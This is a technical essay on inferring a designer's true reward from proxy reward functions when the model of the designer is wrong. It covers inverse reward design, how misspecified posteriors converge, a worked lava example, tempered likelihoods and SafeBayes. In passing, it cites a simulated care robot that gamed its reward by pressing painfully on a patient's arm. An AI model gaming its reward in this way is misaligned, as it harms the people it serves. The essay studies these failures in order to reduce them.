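# Tempering, Model Averaging and Fallback Rules for Reward Inference When the Human Model May Be Wrong

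## Designed rewards as evidence, and how the designer model can be wrong

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from something they have done, such as demonstrating a task, choosing between two outputs or writing down a goal. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A person writes the reward function, a formula that assigns a number to every situation or course of action, and the system usually maximises it as written. Reward inference instead treats the formula as evidence about what its designer wants, which requires a model of how people write such formulas. If that model is wrong, the system can become very confident in a false conclusion.

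In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is the reward function that would exactly express a designer's preferences between outcomes. These preferences are complex and hard to specify, so the designer writes an approximation, the proxy reward, which the system optimises.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy flights for her. She prefers low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover over a $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one while she was testing it. The next list of flights includes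 a cheap overnight one, and the program buys it.

Alice's way of working is normal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars. Eight research teams described how they had designed theirs, and all had adjusted the function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Language models now do much of this work the same way. They propose a reward function, train a system on it, examine the result and revise the function. The proxy rewards can still favor bad behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, describes a simulated care robot that scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

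### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a system should read the proxy as an observation about the true reward, and should read it in the light of the environment the designer had in front of her at the time. The tool for this is Bayes' rule. The system starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate true reward before any evidence. It also needs a likelihood: for each candidate, the probability that a designer who wanted that would write this proxy. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence. With two candidates the rule is easiest to use in the form of odds, which Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write as

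posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under the first candidate ÷ likelihood under the second).

All the psychology is in the likelihood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, where "good" means good by the true reward. As a formula,

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy induces there).

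To compute the probability that the designer would write the proxy if a candidate reward were the true one, the system works out how a robot optimising the proxy would behave in the training environment. It scores that behaviour with the candidate reward, multiplies the score by β and takes the exponential. It then divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over every proxy the designer could have written.

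The formula is a special case of the Boltzmann model, also called the noisily rational model, which is the standard account of human choice in this field. A Boltzmann-rational person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value of the option), where β is the rationality coefficient. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a general form of the model that covers demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as well as proxy rewards. If two options differ in value by Δ, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). This probability is 0.5 when β = 0, about 0.9 when βΔ is 2.2, and close to 1 when β is large.

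The division at the end, by what statisticians call the normalising constant, is important but easy to overlook. Suppose one candidate true reward gives 100 extra points to every possible course of action. Without the division, this candidate would seem to explain any proxy extremely well, since every behaviour scores highly under it. With the division, the extra points appear in the numerator and in every term of the sum in the denominator, so they cancel. The result then depends on whether this proxy does better under the candidate reward than the other proxies the designer might have chosen.

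The constant is also hard to compute, because each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one of their approximations, the system computes how the proxy would make a robot behave in training, then proceeds as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour, so a high β counts as a lot of data.

The paper's example is a robot that must reach a pot of gold across grass and dirt. The designer tests it only on those terrains, and after deployment it meets lava. Two candidate true rewards that differ only on lava give every behaviour the same score in a training environment without lava. The numerator and normalising constant of the likelihood are then the same for both, so the likelihood ratio is exactly one. The proxy therefore carries no information about lava, whatever weight it puts there, and the two candidates keep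 the relative probability they had in the prior. A cautious planner that uses this posterior avoids the lava, as it mostly did in the paper's gridworld experiments. This result depends on the system knowing that there was no lava in training.

### Four errors in the model

The human model can fail in several ways, and they differ a good deal in how much harm they do.

A wrong β is the mildest of these errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, for demonstrations, that a person with twice the assumed β behaves exactly like a person with the assumed β and twice the reward, as long as the doubled reward stays within the method's size limit. The same is true of inverse reward design when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because β and the weights enter the formula only as a product. Doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking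 of outcomes. The error does more damage when the candidate rewards have a fixed scale, because the system then can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward and becomes too sure or too unsure instead.

The problem is worse when the human model has the wrong form, because then no value of β is right. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers. They object that a fixed β treats every human error as uniform random noise, when many errors are systematic. Their example is the Linda problem from psychology. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, then say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist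 movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be the more probable. A Boltzmann chooser with any β of zero or more picks the better of two options at least half the time, so no such β fits these answers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the Boltzmann model does not really capture limited rationality, because a person would need a perfect estimate of each option's worth to choose with exactly the right probabilities.

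Reward designers have biases. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts at work and found that they typically judge how good each action is in each situation, whereas learning algorithms maximise total reward over time. A designer who thinks step by step may give a small bonus for every sensible-looking move and end up with a robot that keeps making such moves and never finishes. This mistake is predictable, but a designer model that assumes random slips does not account for it.

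The form of the model also includes an assumption about how several pieces of evidence hang together. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate proxy for each of several environments. They assumed that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxies are independent of one another, and under that assumption the likelihoods simply multiply:

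P(true reward | all proxies) ∝ P(true reward) × P(proxy 1 | true reward) × … × P(proxy N | true reward).

Treating errors as independent is a fair approximation for proxies that people write one environment at a time, and it worked well in the user studies. People finished 51.4% faster on average than when they designed a single reward for all environments together, and the results lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. The approximation fits successive drafts of one reward function less well, because each draft starts from the last. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later rounds bring diminishing returns because most of these functions are weighted sums, and revision mainly tunes the coefficients. A term missing from the first draft will therefore probably be missing from the fifth, and multiplying five likelihoods counts that one oversight five times. Hadfield-Menell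 and colleagues list independent errors among their model's simplifying assumptions.

The designer model can also be wrong about the training environment. Inverse reward design treats this environment as known, but in practice somebody has to tell the system which maps the designer tested on, and even an accurate list doesn't show what she noticed in them. Freedman and colleagues analyse a closely related error, in which the system is wrong about which options the person considered. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she never saw the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In one of their simulations, a person considers only routes that end at the goal, and so demonstrates a long one that crosses some lava. The robot assumes that she also considered and rejected a route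 that avoids the lava but stops short of the goal, so it ends up with badly wrong beliefs about what she wants. Such errors are often harmless, and in the randomised trials the median loss was zero for every type of mistaken option set. But the worst cases pushed the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

Finally, the true reward may be missing from the hypothesis space, the set of rewards the system can consider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only weighted sums of features, and they warn that the method cannot be expected to work unless one of these sums is close to the true reward. If their robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of the three would capture what the designer wanted. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to an alternative theory of learning, argues that any learner in the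 real world normally has this problem, because the world is more complex than the learner and its hypotheses will not include an exact description of the world.

### What a misspecified posterior converges to

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A system with such a model generally becomes confident despite the mismatch.

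Suppose there are finitely many candidates, all of them wrong, and the observations are independent draws from the same real process. Sosa and colleagues show that under mild conditions the posterior probability of one candidate still goes to one, and that of all the others to zero. The winner is the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real process. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts: the average, over data the real process actually generates, of

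ln(real probability of the observation ÷ probability the candidate gave it).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero for a perfect model and grows as the model assigns lower probability to outcomes that occur often. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a much more general version of the convergence result, for models with infinitely many parameters, and derives how fast the posterior converges.

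Each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by a likelihood ratio, which adds a term to the log odds. After n observations, these terms sum to roughly n times the gap between the two candidates' divergences, so the odds grow exponentially with n. This calculation measures only relative fit, so with enough observations the posterior will put nearly all its probability on a model that predicts terribly if the other predicts slightly worse.

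How much this matters depends on what the nearest candidate gets wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a benign case, in which a statistician fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors and still recovers the right curve when the errors follow another distribution. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner who assumes that coin flips are independent, with some fixed bias. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the learner settles on a probability of one half, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable summary. If the coin comes up in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the learner ends each long run giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, right before a longer run of the other side. The learner's forecasts never settle in this second case, and the theorems don't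 cover it because they require the data to settle into a steady pattern.

In reward inference, the divergence that defines "nearest" compares predictions about the designer's input, meaning which proxy she will write or which demonstration she will give, rather than the rewards themselves. This is a problem because, if the human model is wrong, the reward that best predicts her proxies through that model can be one she would hate, even when her true reward is in the hypothesis space.

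### The lava example

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the robot and the lava. A system assigns a prior probability of one half to lava being harmless and one half to lava being harmful. It receives proxy rewards from a designer. A proxy is "silent" about lava if it contains no term for lava.

The system's designer model assumes that the designer tested her proxy rewards on maps with lava. Under that assumption, if lava were harmful, she would have seen the robot drive into it and added a penalty, so a proxy that omits lava is evidence that lava is harmless. The model therefore gives such a proxy probability 0.9 if lava is harmless and 0.1 if it is harmful. In fact, the designer never considered lava and would have omitted it either way.

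The system receives three successive proxies, none of which mentions lava. It treats them as independent and multiplies their likelihoods, which gives 0.9³ = 0.729 if lava is harmless and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it is harmful. The odds are now 729:1 in favour of harmless, and the probability that lava is harmful has dropped from 50% to 1/730, or 0.14%.

Now the robot comes to a shortcut across lava. Compared with going round, crossing gains 2 if lava is harmless and loses 20 if it is harmful. If the robot assigns probability p to lava being harmful, its expected gain from crossing is 2(1 − p) − 20p = 2 − 22p. A robot that maximises expected value therefore crosses whenever p is below 1/11, about 9.1%.

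| Silent proxies so far | Odds, harmless : harmful | P(harmful) | Expected gain from crossing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% | −9 | go round |
| 1 | 9 : 1 | 10% | −0.2 | go round |
| 2 | 81 : 1 | 1.2% | +1.73 | cross |
| 3 | 729 : 1 | 0.14% | +1.97 | cross |

After three proxies the system crosses, and by its own figures crossing is clearly the better choice. The correct likelihood ratio for a silent proxy was one, because the proxy was certain to be silent whether or not the designer minded lava. A system that knew this would still be at 50% and would put the value of crossing at −9. Across many designers who never thought about lava, half of whom would mind it, the system would state a 0.14% chance of harm each time, but crossing would be harmful in about half the cases. Its probabilities would be very badly calibrated, meaning they would be far from the actual frequency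 of harm.

The convergence result follows from the same numbers. The real process produces silence with probability 1. The divergence from that process is ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, for the "harmless" hypothesis and ln(1/0.1), about 2.303, for the "harmful" one. The difference is ln 9, so each further silent proxy multiplies the odds of "harmless" over "harmful" by nine, and more drafts from the same designer only make the system more certain.

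The failure comes from the wrong training environment. The true reward is among the candidates, and no value of β makes the model match a designer who is always silent, whichever kind of lava it is. At β = 0 the model gives silence a probability of only one half, and at any higher value silence counts as evidence that lava is harmless. Dependence between the drafts makes the error worse. One silent proxy leaves the system at 10%, just on the safe side of the threshold, but the second repeats the same oversight and sends the robot across.

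Builders who suspect that the likelihood is wrong but do not know how have four remedies. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power below one, so that each proxy moves the odds less. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and Rush (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, found that by one measure even a very small chance of misspecification favours such an exponent. Model averaging keeps several models of the designer, perhaps one who tested on lava and one who never thought of it, and weights their conclusions by how well each predicts the data. A residual hypothesis reserves some probability for the case that none of the rewards or models under consideration is right. The literal fallback drops the inference and has the system maximise the proxy reward exactly as the designer wrote it.

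## Tempering: trusting the likelihood less

Tempering keeps the designer model as it is. Before multiplying by the prior, the system raises the likelihood to a power η, the tempering exponent:

tempered posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior.

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the system ignores the data and keeps its prior. An exponent above one makes the data count for more than Bayes' rule allows. Statisticians also call the result a power posterior or a fractional posterior. With two candidate rewards it is again easiest to work in odds:

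posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^η.

Tempering with an exponent η of 0.5 reduces a likelihood ratio of 9 to 3, and an η of 0.25 reduces it to about 1.7. No positive exponent can turn a ratio above one into a ratio below one. If the model wrongly treats silence about lava as evidence that lava is harmless, tempering only weakens that evidence.

### Evidence counted more than once

Tempering is exactly right when the system has counted the same evidence several times. Suppose the three silent proxies in the lava example reflect one decision. The designer left lava out of her first draft, then copied that draft twice while she adjusted other terms. Suppose also, for the moment, that the model is right about a single draft, so one silent proxy favours "harmless" by 9:1. The copies add no evidence, so the correct odds after three drafts are still 9:1. A system that treats the drafts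 as independent gets 9³, or 729:1. An exponent of 1/3 takes the cube root, which brings the odds back to 9:1. The probability that lava is harmful returns to 10%, so the robot goes around it.

With exact copies, the tempered posterior is the same as the one a correct model of the copying would give. This is true for any prior and any number of candidate rewards, because the independence assumption cubes each candidate's likelihood and the exponent of 1/3 undoes the cubing.

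Statisticians use the exponent in this way to convert the amount of data they have into the amount they effectively have. *Quantification of empirical determinacy* (2021), which is about pooling results from separate studies, describes an exponent below one as equivalent to having less data. For classifiers, *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) shows that tempering keeps the same model but counts each training label η times instead of once. The closest precedent for the repeated drafts is *Improved return level estimation via a weighted likelihood, latent spatial extremes model* (2018), which estimates the size of rare extreme events at many locations. Nearby locations tend to record the same events, so an analysis that treats their records as independent understates its uncertainty. The paper gives each location's likelihood an exponent and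 shows that it acts as the proportion of observations there that are effectively independent.

Even when overcounting is the only problem, the right exponent depends on the number of drafts. Real drafts are rarely exact copies, so suppose each later draft has an even chance of repeating the previous draft's treatment of lava and otherwise reflects a fresh decision. After a silent draft, the next is silent with probability 0.95 if lava is harmless and 0.55 if it is harmful. After three silent drafts, the correct odds are 0.9 × 0.95² to 0.1 × 0.55², or about 27:1, which is almost exactly what η = 0.5 gives. After ten silent drafts, the exponent that gives the correct odds is about 0.32, and it keeps falling towards 0.25 with more drafts. For exact copies it falls faster, from 1/3 for three drafts to 1/10 for ten.

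### A fixed exponent in the lava example

In practice, a builder will not know how much copying went on and will pick some exponent in advance. At η = 0.5, three silent proxies give odds of 27:1 and a 3.6% probability that lava is harmful. The robot crosses because this is below its threshold of 9.1%. At η = 0.25, the odds are 5.2:1 and the probability is 16.1%, so the robot goes round.

Then the designer sends seven more drafts, all silent. At η = 0.25 the odds are now 9^2.5, or 243:1. The robot calculates a 0.4% probability of harm and crosses, expecting a gain of 1.91.

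| η | P(harmful) after 3 silent proxies | Decision after 3 | P(harmful) after 10 | Robot starts to cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | cross | about 1 in 3.5 billion | proxy 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | cross | 0.002% | proxy 3 |
| 1/3 | 10% | go round | 0.07% | proxy 4 |
| 0.25 | 16.1% | go round | 0.4% | proxy 5 |

Each silent proxy adds η × ln 9 to the log odds. A smaller η makes each step smaller, but every step goes in the same direction, so the sum eventually passes any threshold. A fixed exponent therefore delays false confidence but doesn't prevent it. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 gives the robot three more drafts before it drives into the lava.

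The designer in the example never considered lava, so the correct probability of harm was 50% throughout. None of the figures in the table is close to that, not even the 10% at η = 1/3, where the exponent corrects for the copying but the system still treats each silence as evidence. Only an exponent of zero gives the correct answer about lava, but the system would then also ignore whatever the proxies correctly convey about grass, dirt and gold.

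### Why the centre does not move

Avella Medina and colleagues prove a general version of the lava example's result for an unknown that can vary continuously, such as the weight a person puts on some feature, rather than take one of two values. Under standard regularity conditions, and with a fixed exponent, the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution as the data accumulate. Its centre is the same as the ordinary posterior's: the maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed data are most probable. Its variance is the ordinary posterior's variance divided by η, so it is as wide as the ordinary posterior would be with ηn observations instead of n.

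With enough data, the tempered posterior is centred on the same value as the untempered one, because raising a likelihood to a positive power η doesn't change which value maximises it. A smaller η lets the prior shift the centre more, but for any fixed η this effect fades as the data grow.

Suppose a system is estimating how much Alice, the flight buyer, would pay to avoid a layover. Her true figure is $5, but the system's model of her is wrong in a way that makes the evidence point to $3, and a single observation has a standard deviation of $4. With η = 0.25 and 16 observations, the posterior is centred near $3 with a standard deviation of $2. The true value is one standard deviation away, so the system still treats it as plausible. With 400 observations, the centre is still $3 but the standard deviation is $0.40, so the true value is five standard deviations away and the system has practically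 ruled it out.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, extended the result to the posterior mean, which a system would use if it had to give a single estimate. In large samples, the mean of the tempered posterior behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate, whether or not the model is correct. They conclude that tempering may make the distribution as a whole more robust, but not its mean. This assumes a fixed exponent. If the exponent shrinks as data arrive, the mean can behave differently, and Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, find that the equivalence stops holding at exponents of around 1/√n.

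Predictions hardly change either. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, simulated 1,000 datasets from a normal distribution and made predictions with exponents from 0.01 to 100. For all exponents above a threshold, which shrank as the sample grew, the predictions were practically the same distance from the truth. They prove that this happens whenever the posterior concentrates, and they found it in a misspecified regression too. So tempering alone can't fix the bad calibration that a wrong model causes. Once there is a moderate amount of data, the predictions come from the best-fitting version of the wrong model, which is itself badly calibrated.

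The choice of exponent can matter more when the sample is small. McLatchie and colleagues give the example of a coin that favours heads but lands tails on every one of a few flips. The maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is then zero, and any finite exponent does better because it leaves the prior some influence. Reward inference from proxies is usually a small-sample problem too, since a designer writes three or ten drafts rather than thousands.

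There is also a sense in which a wide posterior in the wrong place is better than a narrow one in the wrong place, and it explains why Avella Medina and colleagues could find in favour of an exponent below one. They judge a posterior by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior that the correct likelihood would have produced. Take a single unknown whose correct posterior is a normal curve with variance 1/n, and a tempered posterior with variance 1/(ηn) whose centre is off by b. The divergence between them is

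½ × (ηnb² + η − 1 − ln η).

The term with b² measures the divergence due to being centred in the wrong place, and η reduces it in proportion. The term −ln η measures the divergence due to being too wide, and it grows slowly as η falls. If the centre is about ten standard deviations off, so that nb² is 99, the divergence is 49.5 at η = 1 and only 2.3 at the best exponent, η = 0.01, but that exponent removes 99% of the weight of the evidence. In the paper's more general setting, where the model has only a small chance of being wrong, the expected divergence grows in proportion to the error without tempering, and with the logarithm of the error when the exponent is well tuned.

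### Tempering and the rationality coefficient

The Boltzmann model already has a parameter, the rationality coefficient β, that controls how much a human's input counts. Lowering either β or η makes the system's inference less certain, and in one version of inverse reward design the two are the same operation.

That version is the approximation in which a proxy counts as β demonstrations, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as

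P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × [exp(true reward of the behaviour the proxy induces) ÷ sum of exp(true reward) over all possible behaviours]^β.

The square brackets contain the likelihood of one demonstration, and β is an exponent on the entire likelihood. Halving β halves the number of pretend demonstrations, which is the same as tempering with η = 0.5.

The exact model is different. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) writes out the general Boltzmann model with its normalising constant:

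P(reward | choice) ∝ P(reward) × exp(β × value of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all options.

Here β also appears in the sum, and the square root of a sum is not the sum of its terms' square roots. Tempering keeps the same model of the person but counts her choice as half a choice, while lowering β changes the model to one in which she makes more mistakes.

A choice between two drinks shows how tempering differs from lowering β. Under reward A, tea is worth 2 and coffee 0, while under reward B both are worth 0. The two rewards start with equal probability, β is 1, and the person picks tea. The probability of that choice is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881, under reward A and 0.5 under reward B, so the posterior probability of A is 63.8%. With η = 0.5, the system takes the square root of both likelihoods, giving 0.939 and 0.707, and the posterior probability of A is 57.0%. With β = 0.5 and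 no tempering, the probability of choosing tea under reward A is 0.731, and the posterior probability of A is 59.4%.

A gap of two percentage points hardly matters for one choice, but its effect becomes very large over many choices. Suppose the person chooses 100 times and picks tea 70 times.

| Settings | P(reward A) after one choice of tea | P(reward A) after 70 teas and 30 coffees |
|---|---|---|
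| β = 1, η = 1 | 63.8% | 3.3% |
| β = 1, η = 0.5 | 57.0% | 15.6% |
| β = 0.5, η = 1 | 59.4% | 99.97% |

At β = 1, someone with reward A should pick tea 88% of the time and someone with reward B 50% of the time. The observed 70% fits reward B slightly better, so the system concludes that this person has no preference, even though they chose tea more than twice as often as coffee. Tempering makes the system less sure of this conclusion but doesn't change it. With β = 0.5, someone with reward A should pick tea 73% of the time, which fits the data well, so the system concludes that the person prefers tea. A person with reward A and a β of about 0.42 would pick tea 70% of the time. So if the problem is a wrong β, changing β can move the centre of the posterior but tempering can't, which is one reason to infer β together with the reward instead of fixing it.

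In the lava example, halving β happens to have the same effect as tempering with η = 0.5. If silence and a lava penalty are the only options, halving β changes the model's probability of silence from 0.9 to 0.75 under one candidate and from 0.1 to 0.25 under the other. The ratio drops from 9 to 3, as it does with tempering, because the sum over the options is the same for both candidates and cancels.

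*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that, in simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, assuming too high a β hurt the inferred rewards more than assuming too low a β. The paper also shows that a robot becomes more confident as its assumed β increases, and that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β. These results generally favour caution, but the simulated people all followed the Boltzmann model, so the robot was wrong only about the value of β.

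### Tempering only the doubtful source

An exponent on the whole likelihood weakens good evidence along with bad. Suppose the robot in the lava example has also watched a person take a detour around lava, and that a well-tested model makes this detour four times as likely if lava is harmful. Without tempering, the three silent proxies outweigh the detour, giving odds of 729:4 in favour of harmless and a P(harmful) of 0.5%. An exponent of 0.25 on everything raises P(harmful) to 21.4%, but it also shrinks the detour's likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.4. If the exponent applies only to the proxies, P(harmful) is 43.5%.

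Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, worked out how to do this in models divided into modules, each with its own data, that share some unknowns. In reward inference, the shared unknown would be the true reward. Demonstrations could form the trusted module and proxy rewards the doubtful one. The doubtful module would have its own unknowns, such as which maps the designer tested on.

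Inference then takes two steps. The system first learns the true reward from the demonstrations at full strength and the proxies at strength η. It then takes what it has learned about the reward as given and uses the proxies at full strength to learn about the designer's habits, since they may be good evidence about how this designer works even if they are poor evidence about lava. The method is ordinary Bayes at η = 1 and becomes a cut model at η = 0, where the proxies have no influence on what the system learns about the reward. In the lava example, a cut would leave the detour as the only evidence and put P(harmful) at 80%.

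Carmona and Nicholls prove that the method is coherent, meaning that it reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. They choose η by how well the model predicts held-out data, and in their examples the method outperformed both ordinary Bayes and the cut model. For a reward learner, however, biases in the same direction still add up across proxies, as they did with a single exponent. Someone also has to know which module to distrust, which is hard when every module contains a model of the same human.

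*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two reward functions, learned from different sources, that contradict each other. At least one of the models behind them must be wrong, but nobody knows which. The paper's algorithm falls back to a broader distribution over rewards instead of multiplying the likelihoods. In a toy environment, it struck a good balance between caution and keeping the information in the two sources. But the fallback depends on a contradiction, so three silent proxies that agree perfectly with one another would not trigger it.

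### Tempering in reward learning so far

No published experiment appears to have tested tempering in reward inference directly, by starting with a human model known to be wrong, varying η, and checking whether the inferred rewards lead to better behaviour. The case for tempering here is an argument carried over from statistics, although several pieces of work come close to a direct test.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use a tempered likelihood to infer rewards from an expert's behaviour. A non-Markovian reward depends on what happened earlier and not just on the present situation: arriving at the office earns a reward only if the robot has already picked up the coffee. There are millions of candidates even in small problems, so the program searches by proposing changes to its current candidate. It accepts a change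 with probability

min(1, (likelihood ratio)^(1/T) × prior ratio),

where T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on. The exponent is 1/T, and it applies to the likelihood but not to the prior.

They temper to offset the effects of assuming a highly rational expert, not to guard against a wrong human model. They set β to 50 because a low value made bad candidates look plausible. But at 50, even similar candidates have very different likelihoods, so the search gets stuck and the prior, which favours simple rewards, stops mattering. The temperature reduces these differences. It ends at between 50 and 300, which is extreme by statistical standards. In one task, up to 25,000 recorded steps count as about 125. The learner matched its noisy expert on one task and beat it on the other two, with average rewards of 0.68 against 0.55 and 2.0 against 1.37. These results show that heavily tempered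 inference can work, but without an untempered run for comparison, they don't show how much the tempering contributed.

In the related problem of *Bayesian optimisation*, a program looks for the peak of an unknown function and chooses where to measure next. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) constructs a toy case to show the danger of overconfidence. After ten steps, runs with exponents of 1 and 0.5 had found nothing above about 0.82, while a run with an exponent of 0.1 had already reached the region of the true peak, at about 0.93. A robot that can ask its designer questions faces a similar problem, because it has no reason to ask about lava if it is already sure about it. In the theory of reinforcement learning, *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) uses an exponent of at most one half as a standard part of its algorithms, including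 those that learn from preferences. This shows that tempering fits into such algorithms, but the paper uses no data from people.

The closest thing to a direct test favors trusting the likelihood more, not less. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, study reward models that score each step of a language model's reasoning by the chance that the final answer will be correct. They train 20 such scorers and weight each by the likelihood it gives to the number of successes in 16 attempts to finish the same partial solution, after raising that likelihood to an exponent. Bayes' rule uses an exponent of 1, and every exponent they tried was larger, which gives the data more weight. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 55.6% with an exponent of 10, 56.5% with both 20 and 100, and 55.4% with 1,000. Weighting all the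 scorers equally, which amounts to an exponent of zero, gave 55.9%.

These differences are small, and no run used an exponent of one or any value between zero and one. The data also differ from a designer's proxies. Sixteen attempts at a problem are close to independent trials, and they measure whether answers are correct rather than what somebody wants, so there was less reason to distrust the likelihood. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the best exponent is always below one.

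Qiao and colleagues had a systematic error to correct, because their scorers tend to overrate partial solutions when a weaker model has to finish them. They added a step, separate from the exponent, that shifts weight towards the scorers with lower ratings. Without it, average accuracy fell from 56.5% to 55.7%. The step can move the centre of the distribution, which a fixed exponent can't do, but it works only because they knew in which direction the scorers were wrong.

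## How to choose the tempering exponent

After three silent proxies, the robot crosses the lava with an exponent of 0.5 and goes around it with an exponent of 0.25, so a builder needs some way to choose the exponent. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, warn against treating η as one more unknown with a prior and estimating it from the same data as everything else. What the designer does is evidence about the rationality coefficient β, which describes her, but the model doesn't link what she writes to η, which describes how far the system should trust that model.

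In the lava example, suppose a builder chooses η by maximising the tempered likelihood. For three silent proxies, this likelihood is 0.729^η if lava is harmless and 0.001^η if it is harmful. Both are largest at η = 0, because a smaller exponent brings any probability closer to one. The builder would therefore choose η = 0, and so ignore the data, whatever the proxies contained.

The builder could correct for this by rescaling the tempered probabilities of "silent" and "mentions lava" to add up to one. If lava is harmless, the probability of silence is then 0.75 at η = 0.5, 0.9 at η = 1 and 0.99 at η = 2. But this is a new model of the designer, in which η has the same effect as β. Every proxy was silent, so the largest η fits best, and the system relies even more on a faulty model.

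A third option is to pick the exponent whose tempered posterior best predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. For an ordinary parameter, this is the same as choosing the value that makes the whole dataset most probable. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, considered this option first and found that it tends to choose exponents close to 1, which leaves the predictions as bad as they were without tempering.

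### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen's own method, SafeBayes, makes a small change to that third option. It uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis assigned to what happened. The algorithm tries each exponent in a list, which in their main experiment had 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each exponent, it goes through the data in order. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. It then averages the hypotheses' log losses on the new observation, weighted by that posterior, and adds the average to a running total. It chooses the exponent with the smallest total.

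The ordinary Bayesian score is the log loss of the averaged prediction, while the SafeBayes score is the posterior average of the hypotheses' separate log losses. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a coin is fair, and the posterior is split evenly between a hypothesis that gives heads a 20% chance and one that gives it 80%. The averaged prediction is the correct 50%, with a log loss of 0.69 per flip, but the average of the separate log losses is 0.92. The hypotheses' errors cancel in the averaged prediction, so only the SafeBayes score penalises them.

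The two scores agree when the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that make the same predictions. SafeBayes therefore chooses an exponent far below one only if the posterior repeatedly fails to concentrate in this way.

Grünwald and van Ommen tested this on linear regression, where the task is to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The true relationship used four inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. The system could choose among models that used the first p inputs, for any p up to 50. All these models assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was false. Each observation had a 50% chance of being an "easy" point, where every input and the outcome were exactly zero. Otherwise, the inputs were random and the outcome had noise with a variance of 1/20. The easy points had no noise, so they lay exactly on the line that the system was supposed to find.

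These easy points led ordinary Bayes to put most of its probability on models with far too many inputs. Until about 100 observations, its squared error was roughly three times that of the best available model, and it then recovered slowly. When the researchers allowed 100 inputs instead of 50, it recovered much later, and they suspect it would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited. Ordinary Bayes was also overconfident, with errors larger than it predicted.

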